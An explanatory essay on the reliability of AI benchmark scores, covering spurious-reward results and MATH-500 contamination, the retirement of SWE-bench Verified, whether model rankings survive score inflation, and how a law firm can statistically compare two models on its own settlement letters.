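Random rewards can change a model because GRPO limits how far one update can move the probability of each word, typically to within 20% of its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.85, which has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit takes effect, and on average it pushes the word's probability back up. A word at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so their effects cancel out. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever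 the model was already very likely to write.

In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues also blame this limit, and they give an example of a habit it strengthens. Qwen often reasons by writing computer code, even though nothing runs it. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, for an overall accuracy of about 49%. If those two rates had stayed the same, even a complete switch to code would have raised accuracy only to 61%, which is about half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have contributed.

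Wu and colleagues think Qwen's score gains on MATH-500 came from memory. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

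They then trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. This fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it, because long sums also require different skills from competition problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the cause inside the model and found layers that seem to switch it towards memorised answers. However, it treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the study set out to show.

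Some of the gain may not have needed any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including "Spurious Rewards". Most reported a lower starting score than the same model gets in standard tests, often because of a poor prompt or answer format. In several cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen's MATH-500 result by 19.4%.

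These findings show that a gain on one old public test, in one family of models, is poor evidence that a training method works. They don't show that reinforcement learning fails to teach mathematics, since correct rewards worked on both the newer competition and the random arithmetic.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original SWE-bench made models look worse than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers on each, for vague descriptions and for automatic tests that would reject valid solutions. This review ruled out 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of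 the tasks, since the projects' code was public.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard item in model announcements. When the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow progress. On February 23, 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination.

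At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

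The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed. Faulty tasks are more common in that group for the same reason that wrong answer keys were common in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all of them were impossible to solve and the rest were sound, a model solving tasks legitimately could score at most about 84%, just above the best score at the time.

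GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software added this setting. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks.

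This shows that the models had been trained on part of the test, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points they gained from it. Its statement that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development is stronger than its evidence supports. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. That is possible, but OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model.

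OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish task-by-task audit results for either benchmark, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores without the faulty tasks. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about memorisation to their coding scores but still advertise those scores.

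### When a ranking survives

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Much of his explanation is that a benchmark can still rank models reliably when their scores are unreliable.

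His main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to test image-recognition models. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the same procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. They attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder photographs rather than to years of reuse. Counting the whole drop as inflation would therefore be the same mistake as the one described above with models A and B.

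The condition for a sound ranking is simple:

A's apparent lead = A's real lead + (A's inflation − B's inflation).

If every model's score is inflated by the same amount, the test still ranks the models correctly. In the earlier example, A led by 6 points on the old test, but its score was inflated by 8 points more than B's, so B was 2 points ahead without the inflation. ImageNet models usually learned from the same training photographs, which kept differences in inflation small. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so the differences between their models may not be small.

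Hardt and colleagues therefore propose training every model on the same practice questions for the task before testing it, so that no model gains an advantage because its developer happened to include more such questions in its training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), summarising the results in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, report that this equal preparation made rankings on related benchmarks agree better and removed apparent gaps between older and newer models.

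Wang and Heckel developed a version that needs no set of practice questions. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then trains on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. Several open models ranked very differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, before this training and much more similarly afterwards.

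The method also shrank the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of it that other researchers had trained further. In published results, those versions led the original by an average of 27 points, but most of that lead disappeared after all the models received the same preparation. One model, trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so the preparation doesn't erase every real difference.

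Equal preparation can teach every model the format of a test, but it can't remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the answers. MATH-500 is one of the benchmarks in this comparison, and rewarding Qwen for its most common answers could bring out memorised ones. Similar results with Llama models and other tests make this less worrying. Equal preparation also requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

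Evidence on whether contamination changes rankings is mixed. Zhu, whose factor study found that one general score predicts most others, also reports on a price index for AI services based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, though closely ranked models could still have swapped places. But the index's trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. If the index had shown prices halving every year, a change of that size would make the annual fall either 18% or 69%, depending on its direction. The same data could therefore rank models reliably but give a very unreliable estimate of the rate of progress.

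*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reached the opposite result with questions about events. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate when the outcome was known before their training data ended. Removing contaminated questions reduced the set from 208 to 94, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.532. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. Some of this change in the rankings is probably noise, because an accuracy of 70% on 94 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points. But the questions were also unusually vulnerable to contamination, because a model that has read about an event can recall the outcome, and models with later training data have read about more events.

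A sound ranking is enough for someone who has decided to use a model and only has to pick one, provided the candidates cost about the same. A firm can also use a ranking to check whether a new model is better than its current one. If the better model costs twice as much, the firm needs to know how much better it is, and score inflation can distort that figure even when the order is right. Absolute scores also matter to a regulator who sets a threshold for dangerous abilities, and to anyone who estimates how fast AI is improving. The employment lawyer can use a ranking to choose which model drafts her settlement letters. But even the highest-ranked model could get one letter in five wrong, so she needs to know how often it makes mistakes before she decides whether to send the letters without reading every line.

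## How can someone check whether a score applies to their own work?

Suppose a software company offers the employment lawyer's firm a tool for drafting settlement letters and advertises its model's high score on a work-based benchmark. A few minutes spent reading the claim closely can show whether the score is comparable with other companies' scores. To find out how often they would accept the model's drafts, the lawyer can try it on the firm's own letters, which takes days.

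### What to look for in a published claim

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the test, and how many of its tasks the tester ran | Versions with similar names can differ in difficulty. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. |
| The scaffold, tools and settings | On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. |
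| The number of attempts at each task | A model with a 40% chance of success on each attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in four. |
| Who ran the test | A seller can choose which results to publish, and an outside tester can set a model up badly. |
| The error bars | Without them, a lead may be luck. |
| Whether the tasks were public before the model's training ended | The model may have seen the answers. |

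The figures for OpenAI's and Kimi's models come from Epoch AI, which considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up a test of agents.

Readers can easily overlook how many attempts a score allows. In a score labelled "pass@4", a task usually counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can use automatic tests to find the version that works. The lawyer would have to read all four letters to find the good one, so she needs the success rate for a single attempt.

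Developers' own scores are not always inflated. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported with its own results and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. The comparison used only 198 questions, so it could easily have missed an exaggeration of a point or two. Outside testers can also mistake a hosting fault for a weakness in the model, especially with open models, which many companies host. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some returned errors or cut-off replies, and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort.

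If a seller gives no error bars, a reader can estimate them with a shortcut from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is usually close to that of a single score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. For scores near 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could well be chance. The top five systems on *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark in twelve languages, are within 2.8 points of one another, but according to the paper's own calculation, the test can't reliably detect a gap below 3.6 points.

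Even a very large test can leave some models statistically tied. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from Meta's report on Llama 3. Although the test has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. A question-by-question comparison might have separated some of these pairs, but the models' individual answers were not public.

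Few published claims include everything in the table. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may be in a paper or blog post that nobody copied into the records. A score can still be right when a setting is missing, but small differences between it and other scores are meaningless.

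### Audit trails for leaderboards

In an article that *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, has accepted for publication, Ganhotra proposes a rule for anyone who publishes scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and report:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the automatic tests check but the task descriptions leave out
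- what the organisers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and no information about the tasks or how anyone had checked them, so a buyer can only take the score on trust.

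The proposal would have helped readers of SWE-bench Verified scores, but it conflicts with another remedy, keeping the tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme, begun in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. Letting outsiders check individual tasks would weaken the test's protection against leaks. As a reasonable compromise, an independent auditor could inspect the hidden tasks and publish how many were faulty, along with scores that exclude those tasks.

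A complete audit trail would show the lawyer that a model really can do the benchmark's tasks, but she would still have to find out whether it can do her own work.

### Building a small private test

Public bodies have published some guidance on testing. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from an international network whose ten members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers running existing benchmarks and leaves out how to build new ones. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments, but it has to suit every kind of AI system. A law firm comparing two models can use a simpler procedure:

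1. List every settlement letter from the past six months and draw 100 at random. People who pick examples by hand tend to choose interesting ones, whereas a random draw includes dull letters and those that began with a vague email. Leave the instructions as they arrived, because tidying them up would do part of the model's job.
2. Write the acceptance rule before anyone sees an output. The lawyer might accept a letter if she could send it after five minutes of editing, and reject any letter with a wrong deadline, an invented precedent or a concession that the client has not approved.
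3. Run both models with the files and tools they would have at work, and record the version, provider and settings. Try a few other letters first to catch faults in the set-up.
4. Remove the models' names and anything else that identifies them. For each task, decide at random which model's letter the lawyer reads first, since she will check the second one faster once she knows the file.
5. Have a second lawyer grade about 30 of the tasks without seeing the first lawyer's verdicts.
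6. Record the minutes that each letter takes to check and repair, including the accepted ones.

If the two lawyers often disagree, the acceptance rule is probably too vague. They would agree about half the time by chance, so 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Random grading mistakes also make real differences look smaller. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a true gap of 10 points between the models will appear as 8 on average.

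Software can do some of the grading. For a question with one short answer, such as a filing deadline, the firm could use answer matching. An AI judge could grade whole letters, but NAAIMES recommends checking AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample.

### Comparing two models on 100 tasks

Suppose the lawyer accepts 62 of model A's letters and 54 of model B's.

| | B accepted | B rejected |
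|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 42 | 20 |
| A rejected | 12 | 26 |

The models had the same result on 68 tasks, which give no information about which model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains this in its account of McNemar's test, the standard method for such comparisons. Only the other 32 tasks count, and A won 20 of them. If the models were equally good, each would win about half, and the test compares the actual difference with its typical size under chance:

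*z* = (20 − 12) / √(20 + 12) ≈ 1.4.

By convention, a difference counts as significant only if *z* reaches 1.96. A fair coin tossed 32 times would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12 about 22% of the time. A 20 to 12 split is therefore too weak a basis for choosing A if A costs more or is harder to install. If the two are otherwise equal, it still makes sense to choose A.

The result doesn't show that the models are equally good either. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −3 to +19 points. To find out how many tasks would settle the matter, let *d* be the share of tasks on which the models differ and *δ* the gap to detect. The number of tasks is then

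*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *δ*² = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.08² ≈ 390.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gap. With 100 tasks, that chance is only about 29%, and the gap would have to be about 16 points for it to reach 80%. The 390 is an estimate, because it relies on the gap in the first 100 tasks. If A's true lead is 4 points, the firm needs about 1,560 tasks.

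The firm should fix the number of tasks in advance. If it keeps adding letters and stops as soon as *z* passes 1.96, it will often conclude that one of two equally good models is better.

A's acceptance rate is also uncertain. The 95% interval for 62 out of 100 runs from about 52% to 71%, using the Wilson formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists this among the formulas it recommends for small tests. The usual formula gives almost the same interval here but fails badly for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval starts at 84%.

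### Getting more from the same tasks

The lawyer's time records may tell her more than her verdicts. Suppose A's letters take 15 minutes each to check and the rejected ones another 25 to repair, while B's are plainer and take 10 and 15. The average times are

A: 15 + 0.38 × 25 = 24.5 minutes

B: 10 + 0.46 × 15 = 16.9 minutes.

The model with the lower acceptance rate would then save her more time. Recording minutes also gives more information than recording pass or fail. If the time difference between the two letters for each task has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, she needs about 55 tasks to detect this gap with 80% power.

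Having each model do every task several times and averaging the results also reduces chance errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where collecting ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang finds that inconsistent answers usually add more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does, so repetition often helps a lot.

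Repetition is less attractive when people do the grading. If inconsistent answers cause half of the noise in the lawyer's comparison, five letters per task would cut the number of tasks she needs from about 390 to 230. But she would have to grade about 1,150 letters from each model instead of 390. Repetition makes sense for her only if she is short of tasks or if software can grade the letters.

Where the tasks come from matters as well. A hundred letters for ten clients tell her less than a hundred letters for a hundred clients, because a model that misunderstands one client's contracts may fail all ten of that client's letters. If each client supplies *m* letters, and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one client are, from 0 to 1, the sample is worth about

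*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent letters when she estimates one model's acceptance rate. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested formulas of this kind on real benchmark results. For coding tasks from the same software project, *ρ* was typically about 0.04, and for arithmetic problems written from the same template it was about 0.74. With ten letters from each of ten clients, the first value would make the sample worth about 74 letters and the second about 13. Letters to different opponents are probably more like the coding tasks, but letters based on one standard form could be closer to the arithmetic.

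### Keeping the test useful

The firm sends its tasks to an outside company each time it tests a commercial model. If that company trains on them, a later model could have seen the letters. The firm needs a contract that forbids this, also to protect its clients' confidentiality. With open models, the firm can choose the host. Epoch AI treats the developer's own service as a reference for quality, but says it often has weaker data-security guarantees than other hosts. A firm that prefers another host can first run a public benchmark there and check that the score is close to the published one.

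The firm should never adjust its prompts on the tasks it uses for the final comparison. NAAIMES calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. If the firm tries ten equally good prompts on the same 100 letters and keeps the best, luck alone could raise the acceptance rate by up to about 7 points, nearly as much as A's lead.

NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With 100 letters, that split would leave the firm only 20 to 30 for the comparison, which could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. The lawyer would do better to tune her prompts on 20 older letters and keep all 100 for the comparison.

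Tasks also become less useful as a test when the firm reuses them to choose models and prompts, and changes in the law make old letters less typical of current work. The firm could replace a quarter of the tasks after each round with new ones from recent work. It would then need to test the current model on the new tasks too, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

### When to skip the test, and when to go further

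Grading two models on 390 tasks at 15 minutes a letter would take 195 hours. Suppose the firm sends 500 settlement letters a year and a rejected draft takes 25 minutes to repair. An acceptance rate 8 points higher would avoid 40 repairs, saving about 17 hours a year. The firm would need more than ten years to save as many hours as it spent on grading, and both models would be obsolete long before then. An insurer that sends 50,000 such letters a year would save almost 1,700 hours a year and make up the grading time in about six weeks.

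A published ranking is usually enough for a small firm if mistakes are easy to spot and the benchmark includes similar work. The lawyer can use it to pick two or three models, try about 20 letters on each to rule out any that fail badly, and choose among the rest on price. A private test is more worthwhile when the volume of work is high, when one model costs much more than another, or when no published benchmark covers the job.

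Some questions need a trial in live use. A test on old files can't show whether the other side accepts the settlement, or whether a client gives the model the facts it needs. It is also weak evidence about rare, serious errors. If none of 100 letters contains one, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 15 such letters a year. Long projects also need a live trial. Lambert notes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences on benchmarks. People learned how the two models differed by using them, partly from how they behaved over long tasks.

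In a live trial, the firm should log each new matter before a random draw decides whether the lawyer may use the model for it. This keeps her from leaving out the matters that suit the model best, as developers did with their tasks in METR's second trial. Every letter should still get its normal review, and the time spent on drafts she abandons should count against the model.
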